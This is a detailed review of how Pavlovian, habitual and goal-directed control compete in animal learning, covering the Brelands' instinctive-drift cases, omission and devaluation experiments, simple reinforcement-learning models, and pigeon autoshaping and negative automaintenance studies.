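# Competition among Pavlovian, habitual and goal-directed controllers in animal behavior

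## What the three controllers are and how experiments tell them apart

In the study of learning, a controller is a process that can select an action by itself, with its own way of learning and its own errors. Animal behavior researchers usually distinguish three. Pavlovian control produces innate responses, such as approach or freezing, to signals of reward or danger, regardless of what those responses achieve. Habitual control repeats a well-practiced action in its usual situation, even when the animal no longer values the outcome. Goal-directed control selects an action based on the outcome the animal expects and how much it currently values that outcome. Habitual and goal-directed control together make up instrumental control, the selection of actions by their consequences. All three controllers favor the same behavior most of the time, so it is easy to miss that there is more than one.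 Since 1961, however, experimenters have described situations in which they conflict, and in some of these a hungry animal goes without food it could easily have obtained.

Suppose a hungry rat is in a small box with a lever, a food tray and a light. Pressing the lever drops a pellet into the tray. Now and then the light comes on for ten seconds, and a pellet follows whether or not the rat has pressed. After a few days the rat presses the lever often and hurries to the tray whenever the light comes on. Pavlovian control is enough to explain the hurrying, because the light signals food and rats approach places where food is about to appear. The pressing could be a habit, triggered by the sight of the lever after many rewarded presses, or it could look just the same and be part of a plan, made because the rat is hungry and expects a pellet.

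The controllers can produce different behavior when the situation changes. If the rat eats its fill before the session, it would stop pressing the lever under goal-directed control but keep pressing under habitual control. If the experimenter instead cancels the free pellet whenever the rat puts its nose in the tray while the light is on, both kinds of instrumental control would, given time to learn, keep the rat out of the tray until the light goes off. Pavlovian control would keep sending it there, and it would lose pellets as a result. Pavlovian and instrumental control can also conflict when the rat is in danger. If the light signals a shock that a lever press would prevent, a rat that freezes gets the shock.

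### Procedures and controllers

Psychologists have two standard procedures for training animals, Pavlovian and instrumental. *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* (Dayan, Niv and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes them formally by contingency, meaning whether the outcome depends on what the animal does. In a Pavlovian procedure, such as ringing a bell and then delivering meat, food is equally likely whether or not the animal responds. In an instrumental procedure, the two probabilities differ, and food is normally more likely after the response.

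The experimenter's procedure doesn't settle which controller is at work in the animal. A rat that runs to the tray when the light comes on finds food there moments later, so reward may have strengthened the running even though the experimenter never required it. Dayan and colleagues remark that virtually all conditioning situations mix Pavlovian and instrumental arrangements in this way. Holland and Petrovich (2005), reviewing the role of learning in feeding, likewise found it often hard to say how much each contributes, and noted that most analyses of feeding apply one model or the other.

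### The law of effect before 1961

For the first half of the twentieth century, much of the field tried to explain learning with a single principle, which the American psychologist Edward Thorndike formulated as the law of effect. In *Animal Intelligence* (1911), he proposed that when satisfaction closely follows a response, the bond between the situation and the response grows stronger, and the response becomes more likely the next time the situation occurs. Discomfort weakens the bond. He added a law of exercise, under which repetition also strengthens bonds, and claimed that "the laws of exercise and effect account for all learning." On this view, the reward strengthens the connection between situation and response, but the animal learns nothing about the reward itself.

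Edward Tolman, the best-known dissenter, held that rats form a map of a maze, and he had experimental evidence. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes latent learning, in which rats that had wandered through a maze without any reward later learned the way to food there faster than rats new to the maze. They had evidently learned something without reward. This dispute was about what animals learn, and it did not address whether reward can strengthen any response at all.

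B. F. Skinner's work illustrates how the answer "yes" became built into laboratory practice. In his 1938 book (put online by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2016), he confined his own research on rewarded behavior to one response, a rat pressing a lever. The lever was a brass rod 8 cm long, set 8 to 10 cm above the floor. About 10 grams of pressure moved it, and a magazine then dropped a pellet into a tray just beneath. Skinner thought the form of the response mattered little, so one response, or at most a few, could represent the rest.

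He chose that response, however, because he wanted an action that was not part of scratching, eating or climbing, and where rats gnawed the lever he recommended a thicker one. He preferred rats to cats partly because cats have strong reflexes that conflict with confinement. These precautions against conflict between innate and rewarded behavior were a sensible way to get smooth curves, but they also made his box unlikely to reveal such conflict.

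The animal trainers Keller and Marian Breland later wrote in *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961) that behaviorists had tacitly assumed that an animal arrives in the laboratory as a blank slate, that differences between species are insignificant, and that all responses are about equally easy to condition to all stimuli. Skinner replied that "no reputable student of animal behavior" had ever taken that position, according to a page on the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Contingencies of Reinforcement*.

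Skinner has a point about what people wrote. Thorndike had listed the "readiness" of a response to be connected with a situation among the conditions on his law, and conceded that some responses seem to connect more easily than others. But he found this condition harder to illustrate than the rest and spent only a few lines on it. The Brelands' list still seems to me a reasonably fair description of what people did in the laboratory, where they used one species and one convenient lever to represent a great deal of behavior.

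### The omission schedule

An experimenter can test whether an action depends on its consequences by making those consequences bad and leaving the signal in place. This is the omission schedule, which Dayan and colleagues credit to F. D. Sheffield (1965). In the example, the light still comes before food, but a pellet always follows if the rat stays out of the tray while the light is on and never follows if it enters, the reverse of ordinary instrumental training. If the rat keeps entering during the light, reward for entering cannot be maintaining the behavior.

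Pavlovian control should not keep the rat entering at its full rate either. Every entry cancels a pellet, so the light becomes a poorer signal of food, and approach should weaken. The rat then stays out more often, more pellets arrive, and the light becomes a better signal again. The rat should settle at an intermediate rate of entering, or alternate between entering more and entering less, and lose food in either case.

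A drop in responding is hard to interpret on its own because the light also predicts food less reliably. Experimenters therefore add a yoked animal, which gets food whenever its partner on the omission schedule does, regardless of its own behavior, so both animals see the same pairings of signal and food. Harris, Andrew and Kwok (2013), in *Magazine approach during a signal for food*, made this comparison with rats entering a food tray, and the omission rats entered less than the yoked ones. The omission rule might have reduced entries, or accidental reward might have increased the yoked rats' entries. The experiments supported the first explanation, and Harris and colleagues concluded that tray entries during the signal are largely or entirely Pavlovian. Still, the suppression suggests that consequences had some influence on the omission rats, so it is safer to treat the test as a measure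 of how much Pavlovian control remains than as a yes-or-no test for it.

Since 1969, the classic case has been pigeons that peck a lit key even though each peck cancels their food. Comparable tests with punishment are scarcer. One difficulty, according to Dayan and colleagues, is that an experimenter needs one predictable response to apply the omission rule to. Food almost always elicits approach, whereas pain may elicit withdrawal, freezing or even attack.

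### Outcome devaluation

Experimenters separate habits from goal-directed actions by changing the value of the outcome. An omission schedule is little help here, because both kinds of behavior depend on consequences and should eventually adapt. Dolan and Dayan give two criteria for calling an action goal-directed: it must reflect knowledge of what the action leads to, and the animal must want that outcome at the moment of choice. A habit fails the second criterion because it was established by past reward and is unaffected by the reward's present value.

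Drummond and Niv describe the usual experiment in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*. The rat first learns to press a lever for pellets. Then, away from the lever, it eats some pellets and receives an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it ill, so it comes to dislike them. A gentler alternative is to let the rat eat its fill of pellets. Finally, the experimenter returns the lever and counts the rat's presses without delivering any pellets.

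The test must withhold the pellets because, if the rat got the now unpleasant food straight after pressing, even a pure habit would weaken through ordinary learning. Without pellets, the rat can press less only by combining two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets have become bad. A rat that presses as much as before has not combined them, and its pressing counts as habitual, provided a check confirms that it now dislikes the pellets. Experiments from 1981 on found both patterns in rats, depending largely on how long the rats had trained.

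Dolan and Dayan also describe a test that changes the link between action and outcome but not the outcome's value. The experimenter starts giving the rat the same food whether or not it presses the lever. If pressing is under goal-directed control, it declines because it no longer gains the rat anything.

| If this controller governs the response | Omission schedule | Outcome devaluation, tested without food |
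|---|---|---|
| Pavlovian | The rat keeps entering the tray, perhaps less often, and loses pellets | No single prediction: some innate responses fall, others persist |
| Habitual | The rat learns, by trial and error, to stay out | The rat presses as much as one that still likes the pellets |
| Goal-directed | The rat stays out once it has learned the rule | The rat presses less from the start of the test |

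Pavlovian responses differ in their sensitivity to devaluation. In *Multiplicity of control in the basal ganglia*, Bornstein and Daw (2011) distinguish consummatory responses, which reflect the particular outcome the animal expects, from preparatory ones, which do not. Only consummatory responses should change as soon as the outcome is devalued. Pool, Pauli and colleagues used eye-tracking and devalued rewards in *Behavioural evidence for parallel outcome-sensitive and outcome-insensitive Pavlovian learning systems in humans*, and reported both kinds of response in people. A response that survives devaluation may therefore be Pavlovian rather than habitual, and telling the two apart requires an omission schedule or a similar test.

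### Values, errors and choices

Computational models of these controllers come from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how a system can learn to act so as to collect reward. The central quantity is value, the reward to expect in a situation or after an action. Write v for the value of the light and r for the reward that actually follows, with r = 1 for a pellet and r = 0 for none. After each trial the learner updates v by the rule

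v ← v + η(r − v)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what came and what the learner expected. The learning rate η, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error goes into the new estimate. Let η = 0.2 and start from v = 0:

- On trial 1 a pellet comes. The error is 1 − 0 = 1, and v rises to 0.2.
- On trial 2 a pellet comes again. The error is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and v rises by 0.16 to 0.36.
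- On trial 3 no pellet comes. The error is 0 − 0.36 = −0.36, and v falls by 0.072 to 0.288.

If every trial brought a pellet, the errors would shrink and v would approach 1.

The learner updates the values of actions by the same rule. The value of pressing is q(press) and the value of doing nothing is q(wait), and each is updated only on trials when the learner takes that action. When reward comes after several steps, r alone leaves out the later reward, so the learner adds the value of the situation it has just reached. For example, a press doesn't feed the rat directly, but it leads to a pellet in the tray, and the learner uses the value of that situation to update q(press).

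Values still have to become choices. A common formula is the softmax rule, which for two actions reads

p(press) = exp(µ·q(press)) / [exp(µ·q(press)) + exp(µ·q(wait))]

Here µ controls how strongly the learner favors the better action. If q(press) = 0.5 and q(wait) = 0, the rat presses 62 percent of the time with µ = 1 and 92 percent with µ = 5. With µ = 0, it chooses either action with equal probability.

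On the omission schedule, entering the tray during the light always earns 0 and staying out always earns 1, so the two learned values settle at 0 and 1. With µ = 5, the rat should then stay out on more than 99 percent of trials. An old habit could delay this only briefly, because at η = 0.2 an entry value of 0.9 falls to about 0.1 after ten unrewarded entries. Learned action values therefore can't by themselves explain why a rat would keep entering the tray and losing the reward. In 2006, Dayan and colleagues proposed a model in which innate responses compete with learned actions.

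The learner described so far is model-free. It stores a value for each action, learned from past rewards, but doesn't store what the action leads to. A model-based learner instead stores the structure of the situation, such as "a press brings a pellet" and "a pellet is worth 1," and computes the value of pressing when it has to choose.

After devaluation, the model-based and model-free learners assign different values to the same action. Suppose a trained rat has q(press) = 0.9, and illness then cuts the value of a pellet from 1 to 0. The model-based learner multiplies the chance of a pellet by its new value and gets 0 before pressing again. The model-free learner still has 0.9, because it did not press while it was falling ill and so had no prediction error to update that value. As Drummond and Niv explain, it cannot subtract the pellet's contribution afterwards because it never stored the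 parts of the total.

The stored value starts to fall during the test because presses bring nothing, going from 0.9 to 0.72 and then to 0.58. This happens whether or not the experimenter has devalued the pellets, so the informative measure is not the decline in pressing but the difference, early in the test, between rats whose pellets were devalued and rats whose pellets were not.

Looking up a stored number is quick, but the number takes many trials to become accurate and lags behind when the world changes. Planning adapts at once, but it requires a search through possible futures that grows with every further step. Drummond and Niv credit Nathaniel Daw and colleagues with proposing that habits are model-free and goal-directed actions are model-based. This is a theory about the mechanism. Behavioral tests define the two kinds of action, so the definitions would still hold if the theory were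 wrong.

Pavlovian control fits less neatly into this scheme. In the 2006 model, the rat learns the value of the light by the prediction-error rule above, exactly as it would learn the value of an action. But the response that goes with the light, approach, is fixed in advance, so the rat only has to learn that the light means food.

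## 1951–1961: trained animals that drifted back to instinct

The first of these conflicts came to light at Animal Behavior Enterprises, a company that Keller and Marian Breland, two former students of Skinner, founded in 1947 to train animals with his methods. In 1955 they opened the IQ Zoo, where trained animals performed for visitors. *More Misbehavior of Organisms* (Bihm, Gillaspy and Abbott, 2010) reports that most of the company's projects were outside the zoo and included work for the military, fairs, parks and businesses.

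In their optimistic first report, published in 1951, the Brelands wrote that principles from the laboratory could control behavior outside it, across a large part of the animal kingdom. Ten years later they had trained over 6,000 animals of 38 species, including reindeer, cockatoos, porpoises and whales, and still considered the project a success. But as they tried exhibits less like the Skinner box, well-trained behavior kept breaking down. In their 1961 paper they described in detail five cases, picked "more or less at random" from a great many.

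### The cases

The Brelands wanted a display in which a raccoon puts money in a piggy bank. They first gave a tame raccoon food for picking up a coin, which it learned easily. Then they brought in a 5-inch metal box and gave food only when the coin went into it. The raccoon had trouble letting go of the coin, and would rub it against the inside of the box, pull it out again and clutch it for several seconds before dropping it. When the Brelands required two coins for each reward, the raccoon spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing brought no food, but it grew worse over time, and the Brelands gave up on the display.

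Pigs had a similar job. They carried large wooden coins to a bank several feet away and usually got food after every four or five. At first a pig would run to each coin and carry it back quickly and neatly. After some weeks or months it still ran eagerly to the coin, but on the way back it dropped the coin, rooted at it with its snout, tossed it in the air and rooted again. The Brelands suspected that the pig wasn't hungry enough, so they made it much hungrier, but the rooting got stronger. Eventually the pig took about ten minutes to move four coins about six feet, too slow to earn enough food in a day. The same thing happened with other pigs.

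In a vending exhibit, a chicken pulled a rubber loop when a light came on, and a plastic capsule with a toy inside rolled down a 16-inch slide and stopped near the end. One or two straight pecks knocked it out to the customer, and a feeder then delivered food. Most chickens learned this quickly, but about 20 percent failed. After knocking out a few capsules, they started to grab them, drag them back into the cage and pound them on the floor. Some did this with more than half their capsules. The exhibit was in effect an accidental omission schedule, because a chicken that dragged a capsule away lost the food that a peck would have earned. The chickens had first practiced on capsules that lay still, and the grabbing almost always began only once the capsules rolled.

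In the baseball exhibit, a chicken pulled a loop at one end of a 4-foot cage to swing a small bat. If the ball reached the back fence of a miniature field, a feeder at the other end of the cage sounded and the chicken ran to eat. This worked until the Brelands removed the cage to take photographs. Well-trained chickens then jumped onto the field as soon as the ball moved and chased it, pecking at it, so the Brelands had to put the cage back. The chickens had never been able to reach the ball before, and chasing it had never brought them food.

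The fifth case is the "dancing chicken," which the Brelands set apart from the others. They wanted a chicken only to stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds before it got food. More than half of the chickens began to scratch vigorously while they waited, and they scratched more persistently when the wait was longer. The Brelands added a four-note tune and presented the scratching as a dance. A chicken could make over 10,000 unnecessary scratches in a three-hour working day.

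The chicken's dancing does not delay its food, since the bird must wait anyway. Skinner had argued in 1948 that food delivered on a timer strengthens whatever the animal happens to be doing, and he called the result superstition. The Brelands conceded that this could conceivably explain the scratching. The explanation is not an obvious fit, because accidental rewards should strengthen different actions in different birds, and most of these birds scratched. Waiting for food also seems to produce activity of its own. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) noted that pigeons on timed food schedules often pace and turn in circles while they wait, and that rats on such schedules drink excessively.

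### Instinctive drift and the law of effect

In the other four cases, the animals had already learned the rewarded action and then did something else. The Brelands recognized the new behavior as each species' usual way of getting food. Pigs root, chickens hammer seed pods open and kill insects and grubs, and a raccoon's rubbing may strip the shell from a crayfish. They named the change instinctive drift and summarized it as "learned behavior drifts toward instinctive behavior." They proposed that when an animal has strong instinctive behavior close to the trained response, continued training will move the animal toward the instinctive behavior, even if this delays or prevents the food.

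The raccoon's rubbing and the chickens' chasing grew stronger or appeared at full strength without earning any reward, although under the law of effect, responses grow stronger because they are rewarded. Both behaviors also took more effort than the trained action, whereas psychologists expected animals to settle on the least effortful way to get a reward. The Brelands considered the delay most damaging. The raccoon could eat as soon as it dropped the coins, but it put this off for minutes when nothing in the arrangement required it to. Finally, the hungrier pigs worked more slowly, when hunger should have made them work faster for food.

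Delayed reward doesn't explain why the pigs rooted the coin instead of carrying it directly. Food did follow the rooting after some minutes, and delayed reward may still strengthen the behavior that came before it. But carrying the coin directly led to the same food sooner, so the law implies that direct carrying should have become stronger than rooting. Delayed reward also doesn't explain why animals grabbed the capsules, which canceled the food, or chased the baseball, which had never been rewarded.

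How badly misbehavior damages the law of effect depends on how the law is stated. Burgos (2015), in *Misbehavior in a Neural Network Model*, quotes Skinner's 1938 version, in which an operant (a response the animal emits without a particular stimulus forcing it) gains strength if a reinforcing stimulus follows. Burgos observes that this version does not predict misbehavior. It doesn't rule misbehavior out either, because it does not cover responses that no reward follows. Thorndike's stronger claim, that effect and exercise account for all learning, can't be defended this way.

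The Brelands concluded more broadly that three assumptions they attributed to behaviorists were no longer tenable. The first was that an animal starts as a blank slate, which is hard to reconcile with the ball-chasing. The second was that differences between species are unimportant, but they evidently matter, since pigs and raccoons treated coins differently, in just the way that their feeding differs. The third was that all responses are about equally easy to condition. The Brelands listed smaller failures that contradicted this, including cats that would not leave the feeder, rabbits that would not go to it, and many species that they could hardly train to vocalize for food. They argued that no one could adequately understand, predict or control a species' behavior without knowing its instincts, evolutionary history and ecological niche.

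All of this evidence comes from trainers' reports. The paper has no control groups or session-by-session counts, it gives failure rates for only some exhibits, and its raccoon case involves one animal. Such reports can establish that the behavior occurs, and they are more credible because the Brelands had a commercial reason to want it not to occur. They are much weaker evidence about its causes. The Brelands inferred that the rooting was feeding behavior because it looked like feeding behavior, and they had no comparison animals that handled coins without getting food for it.

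Instinct is also an incomplete explanation. As Burgos points out, a wooden coin is not food, yet the animals directed these supposedly innate responses at it when no food was present. They must have learned something about the coin. Evolutionary history can explain why pigs root, but not what kind of learning made them root at coins or how the rooting displaced the carrying.

### Rats and ball bearings

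Boakes, Poli and colleagues (1978), in *A study of misbehavior*, reproduced in the laboratory the problem the Brelands had reported. Their rats had to obtain a ball bearing and drop it down a hole to get food or water. Many were slow to deliver the balls and often tried to chew them first. Four experiments used the same rats, and a final experiment with new rats produced similar results.

The rats tended to take longer when they worked for food than for water, and longer still when the researchers replaced the steel balls with nylon ones. Both rewards required the rats to drop a ball down a hole, so the difficulty of that action alone is unlikely to explain why they took longer for food.

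Boakes and colleagues did not find support in rats for the Brelands' claim that hunger makes misbehavior worse. They varied how hungry or thirsty the rats were, by depriving them and by feeding them beforehand, and detected no effect on how long the rats took to deliver the ball, although other measures of performance did change. The Brelands' claim therefore rests mainly on their pigs. The result still fits poorly with the law of effect, which implies that a hungrier rat should deliver the ball sooner.

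Boakes and colleagues explained the chewing as Pavlovian. The trainer gives food only when the rat delivers the ball, so the rat sees, smells and holds a ball shortly before every meal. The ball becomes a signal of food, as reliable as the light in a Pavlovian experiment, and triggers the rat's innate responses to food. These responses compete with letting go of the ball. On this account, the trainer unintentionally creates the conflict, because each successful delivery also pairs the ball with food again. The animal need not gain anything by chewing, and species with different innate responses to food should misbehave in different ways.

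If this is right, pairing the ball with food should be enough to produce the behavior, even when the rat doesn't have to do anything. Timberlake, Wahl and King tested this in 1982. In one of their experiments, which Burgos summarizes, a ball bearing preceded food whatever the rats did. In two others, the rats had to touch the bearing to be fed. When they had to touch it, they gnawed, pawed, carried and nosed it, which tended to delay their food. They did much the same when they didn't have to touch it. The Brelands' reports lacked this comparison, and it is good evidence that the misbehavior doesn't depend on rewarding rats for handling the ball. From 1968 on, experiments with pigeons that peck lit keys supported the same conclusion.

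The Pavlovian explanation accounts less well for the timing. The pigs carried coins properly for weeks or months before they began to root, even though the coins had signaled food since early in training. In a 2006 model where Pavlovian responses compete with learned actions, the delay occurs because the trained action gradually becomes a habit.

### The feeding system behind the response

The simplest version of the Pavlovian account is stimulus substitution, in which the signal takes the place of the reward, so the animal treats the ball as if it were food. Both groups of researchers doubted it. Boakes and colleagues argued that if rats treated a water ball as water and a food ball as food, delivery times should have differed more than they did. Substitution also doesn't explain why nylon balls slowed the rats, since nylon and steel balls predicted the same reward. The rats may have slowed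 because nylon is better to chew.

William Timberlake developed an alternative, behavior-systems theory, which holds that an animal comes with an organized system for each major task, such as feeding or defense. Each system includes sensitivities to particular stimuli, ready-made movements, and motivational states that make some of those movements more likely. In *Integrating niche-related and general process approaches in the study of learning*, Timberlake (2001) distinguished four such states in the feeding system: a general search for distant food, a focused search for food nearby, handling and eating, and a renewed search of the same spot after eating. Learning that an object predicts food engages this system, and the response then depends on the object and on how soon the food is due. A small rolling ball that comes just before food is enough like an insect that a rat will chase, seize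 and bite it. This would explain why the Brelands' chickens calmly pecked still capsules off the slide and rarely began to grab and pound them until the capsules rolled.

The theory also predicts, as stimulus substitution does not, that animals that hunt moving prey should respond more to a rolling ball than animals that mostly eat plants, even if the ball predicts the same pellets. Timberlake and Washburne (1989), in *Feeding ecology and laboratory predatory behavior toward live and artificial moving prey*, tested seven rodent species bred in the laboratory, nearly all without experience of prey. They first dropped a live cricket into the home cage of each of six animals per species. With four other animals per species, they then rolled a ball bearing through a chamber ten times a day. At first the ball came without food. For the next ten days, a pellet came as the ball left the chamber,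 and for twelve days after that, a pellet came only if the animal had touched the ball.

| Species, from most to least carnivorous | Killed the cricket | Touched the ball: no food | Touched the ball: food always followed | Touched the ball: food only after a touch | Went to the food tray instead, when food always followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasshopper mouse | 100% | 20% | 7.5% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
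| California mouse | 100% | 15% | 10% | 52.5% | 65% |
| Deer mouse | 83% | 7.5% | 12.5% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| White-footed mouse | 83% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 42.5% | 65% |
| Mongolian gerbil | 33% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 52.5% |
| Egyptian spiny mouse | 33% | 0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 70% |
| Cotton rat | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

*Ball and tray columns give the average share of trials.*

The four species that readily killed crickets learned to touch the ball for food, and the other three hardly did. This result contradicts the assumption that all responses are about equally easy to condition. The animals often handled the ball the way they hunted. California mice lunged at both crickets and balls with outstretched paws, and spiny mice ran alongside both and bit at them. The observer who recorded behavior toward the ball did not know how the species feed or how they had treated the crickets.

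These results call for caution because only four animals per species were tested and the evidence across species is correlational. The cotton rats barely moved once balls or crickets had appeared, so fear may explain their scores. Two gerbils reached 30 to 40 percent after the researchers trained them in small steps, so their species can learn the response, though with difficulty.

Simple pairing, in which food always followed the ball, had led rats in the earlier experiments to handle the ball more, but these rodents, surprisingly, mostly went to the food tray. They had evidently learned that the ball signaled food, but their innate response was to approach the tray instead of the ball. Timberlake and Washburne suggested that the balls may have come too often, or been too large and heavy, to pass for prey unless the animal had to touch them. Knowing that a token signals food is therefore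 not enough to predict misbehavior, which also depends on which response the signal triggers and whether that response interferes with the trained action. Timberlake, Wahl and King had already allowed for this in 1982, when they proposed that food-related responses could help the trained action, leave it unaffected or interfere with it.

Timberlake and Washburne also mention a 1988 experiment that resembles outcome devaluation. After poisoning, rats refused to eat but kept making predatory responses to the ball. So at least some of these responses persist after the food has lost its appeal, and a researcher who used only a devaluation test could mistake them for habits.

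Boakes and colleagues left open why earlier studies of animals working with tokens had not reported misbehavior if it is this easy to produce. Timberlake's plausible answer is that experimenters adjust the apparatus until the animal behaves and rarely write about the adjustments. When he built levers for rats from scratch, the rats chewed, tugged and shook them, and in his experience misbehavior is "more the rule than the exception" with a new response or species. His best example is from the 1930s, when Skinner trained a rat named Pliny to drop a marble into a hole. Pliny kept mouthing the marble and pulling it back as it disappeared, and Skinner stopped this by building a chimney around the hole. Skinner had seen something very close to the raccoon's behavior more than twenty years before the Brelands' paper and had treated it as a fault in the equipment.

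### Skinner and the Brelands afterward

The 1961 paper's title plays on Skinner's *The Behavior of Organisms*, and a page from St. Bonaventure University calls it a playful jab at the Brelands' mentor. In a 2001 interview that CattleDog Publishing put online, Marian Breland Bailey (formerly Marian Breland) recalled that many behavior analysts took the paper as a sign that she and Keller were abandoning the field. "Skinner took it that way himself at first," she said, "but we made up with him."

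In his published reply, Skinner denied that any reputable researcher had held the three assumptions. He responded similarly to the broader dispute over nature and nurture. Midgley and Morris, who defend behavior analysis against the charge that it attributes everything to the environment, cite his 1977 article for the view that the field stands "on the middle ground" between the two. This fairly describes his stated position, but that position does not answer the Brelands' practical complaint that nothing in their training had prepared them for a pig that would go hungry rather than put down a coin properly.

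Marian Breland Bailey repeated that complaint in 1993, when she and her second husband, Robert Bailey, joined a debate about myths in behavior analysis. *Misbehavior* (Bailey and Bailey, 1993) argued that many of the field's proponents had failed to recognize how much species differences matter. But she did not think the 1961 paper had refuted conditioning. In the interview she said it meant only that people needed to look at other animals and see what they were doing, "because they had forgotten how to do that." She regretted that Keller's outspokenness had probably led some readers to misunderstand it. The company kept using Skinner's methods and trained more than 15,000 animals of 140 species over 47 years.

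## 1968–1986: birds that approach food signals at the cost of food

The Brelands had trained all their animals to work for food, so it was hard to tell how much the training had contributed to the misbehavior. Seven years after the Brelands' paper, Brown and Jenkins showed in *Auto-shaping of the pigeon's key-peck* (1968) that pigeons will peck at a signal of food without such training. For a few seconds they lit a response key, a small disk on the cage wall that registers pecks, and then let the pigeon eat grain from a feeder below the key, no matter what the bird had done.

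They had hoped to avoid shaping, the usual first step, in which an experimenter rewards a bird for getting closer and closer to the key until it pecks. Lewon and Domjan (2026) report in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* that 68 of the 70 pigeons pecked the lit key at some point in two sessions of 80 trials. Most first pecked it between trials 20 and 40. Psychologists now call the procedure autoshaping.

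The result was surprising because the pigeon's key peck, along with the rat's lever press, was the standard example of behavior learned from its consequences. Fifteen years earlier, in *Science and Human Behavior*, Skinner had largely confined Pavlovian conditioning to glands and smooth muscles, which serve the body's "internal economy." That description fits a dog's salivation but not a pigeon walking up to a disk and pecking it. Staddon and Simmelhag noted that principles of conditioning modeled on salivation did not address responses aimed at an object.

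Because grain soon followed each peck, accidental reward might explain why pigeons kept pecking, but it can't explain the first peck. Brown and Jenkins therefore measured how long each pigeon took to make its first peck. Pigeons reliably started to peck only when the light came before the grain, not when the grain came first or when the two came at unrelated times.

Staddon and Simmelhag got a related result without any light when they repeated Skinner's 1948 "superstition" experiment. They fed four pigeons every 12 seconds regardless of what the birds did. Early in the interval the birds flapped, turned or paced, each in its own way. But six to eight seconds after the last feeding, all four began to peck at the wall around the feeder and usually continued until the grain came. If accidental reward had produced this behavior, the four birds should have developed different habits.

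### Pecks that cancel food

A stricter test for accidental reward is the omission schedule, which Sheffield had devised for salivating dogs. According to Lewon and Domjan, one of his dogs, Vicki, kept salivating through 800 trials on which salivating canceled her food. Williams and Williams applied the same rule to pigeons in *Auto-maintenance in the pigeon* (1969). They lit the key for six seconds and then gave grain, but a peck turned the light off at once and canceled the grain for that trial. The procedure is called negative automaintenance because pecking loses the pigeon food instead of earning it.

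Ten pigeons in the first experiment worked under this rule from the first trial. They varied a great deal, but all ten began to peck and only one stopped. Others had first earned grain by pecking. When Williams and Williams switched them to the omission schedule, they pecked only slightly less and continued for more than 1,000 trials. Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, point out that only one bird, P19, collected more than 90 percent of the available food. Every other pigeon therefore lost at least a tenth of the available food while it was hungry. Grain could not have rewarded these pecks, since each peck canceled the grain that would have followed.

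The second experiment, a control, confirmed that pigeons keep pecking the key light only if food follows it at least sometimes, so they weren't pecking at just anything that lit up.

In the third experiment, Williams and Williams added a second key, which lit up and went dark with the first. Pecks at this "irrelevant" key did not affect the delivery of grain. The pigeons still pecked, but mostly at the irrelevant key, so they collected more food. Williams and Williams then swapped the keys' roles without signaling the change, and the pigeons soon moved their pecks to the newly irrelevant key. This shows that the birds were sensitive to the effects of pecking and able to redirect it, though they found it much harder to stop pecking altogether.

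The pairing of light with food doesn't explain the pigeons' preference for the harmless key, because the two lights came on and went off together and grain followed both equally often. The birds may have learned what their pecks did, or pigeons may learn about a light mainly while attending to it. Lesaint and colleagues built the second possibility into a computer model, in which a simulated pigeon updates a key's value only after an action directed at that key. Nothing follows a peck at the negative key, so its value falls, whereas grain follows a peck at the irrelevant key. The simulated birds switched keys much as the real ones had. The switching therefore doesn't prove that pigeons understood the rule, but it does show that the plainest Pavlovian account, a count of how often each light precedes food, is too simple.

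In their fourth experiment, Williams and Williams tested what makes a second key an effective distraction. They introduced a key that stayed lit all the time and changed position after each trial. Pigeons generally pecked this key when it was the only one lit, though some ignored it. When the negative key was also lit, they pecked the negative key and lost food, even though they could have pecked the harmless key beside it. The irrelevant key from the third experiment, which lit up only before food was due, again drew pecks away from the negative key. A second key was therefore an effective distraction only if its light signaled that food was coming soon.

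### How much the consequences matter

When pecking cancels food, food also follows the light less often, so isolating the effect of the omission rule requires a yoked comparison. Schwartz and Williams made this comparison within individual pigeons in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance* (1972). On some trials the key was red, and a peck canceled the grain. On others it was white, and pecking did not affect whether grain came, but grain came as often as the bird had obtained it on red trials.

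All eight pigeons pecked substantially more at the white key, though they did not stop pecking the red one. On occasional trials that offered both keys at once, they preferred the white key, and when the colors exchanged roles, their behavior shifted too. The omission rule therefore had an effect that a poorer light–food pairing can't explain. Accidental reward may have raised pecking at white, but that would also mean the pigeons were sensitive to what followed their pecks.

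A second paper from the same year suggests why the rule reduced pecking without abolishing it. In *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, Schwartz and Williams (1972) timed how long the beak held the key down. On negative automaintenance, almost all pecks lasted less than 20 milliseconds. Pecks were generally two to five times longer when pigeons had to earn grain, either by making a fixed number of pecks or by pecking after a fixed time had passed. When the researchers rewarded pecks of one duration rather than another, only the number of long pecks changed. Every bird's earliest pecks were short, whatever the procedure.

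Schwartz and Williams proposed that short pecks belong to the pigeon's normal feeding pattern and that food increases them directly, whereas long pecks depend on their consequences. In the terms used here, short pecks are under Pavlovian control and long pecks are under instrumental control. An ordinary response key records either kind as one switch closure. If there are two kinds of peck, the total can therefore mix the output of two controllers, and when it falls by half, one kind may have disappeared while the other is unchanged.

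### Could something else reward the pecks?

Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland (1972), and then Steven Hursh, Douglas Navarick and Edmund Fantino (1974), proposed that reward still controlled the pecking through conditioned reinforcement, in which an event that regularly accompanies food becomes rewarding itself. On trials without a peck, the key went dark just as the grain arrived. A peck cancelled the grain but immediately darkened the key, an event that usually came with grain. If that event was rewarding enough, the law of effect could explain the pecking.

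In *The Role Of Positive Conditioned Reinforcement In The Maintenance Of Keypecking*, Barry Schwartz tested this by keeping the light on until the period for eating was over, so that its going off no longer signaled food. Pecks still canceled the grain but left the light on. If darkness had been rewarding the pecks, they should have largely disappeared. Instead, the pigeons pecked, and so lost the grain, on 50 to 66 percent of trials. The change in the light may well have contributed to the pecking in the original procedure, but pigeons evidently don't need it to keep pecking. It also can't explain their first peck, which happened before any peck had turned the light off.

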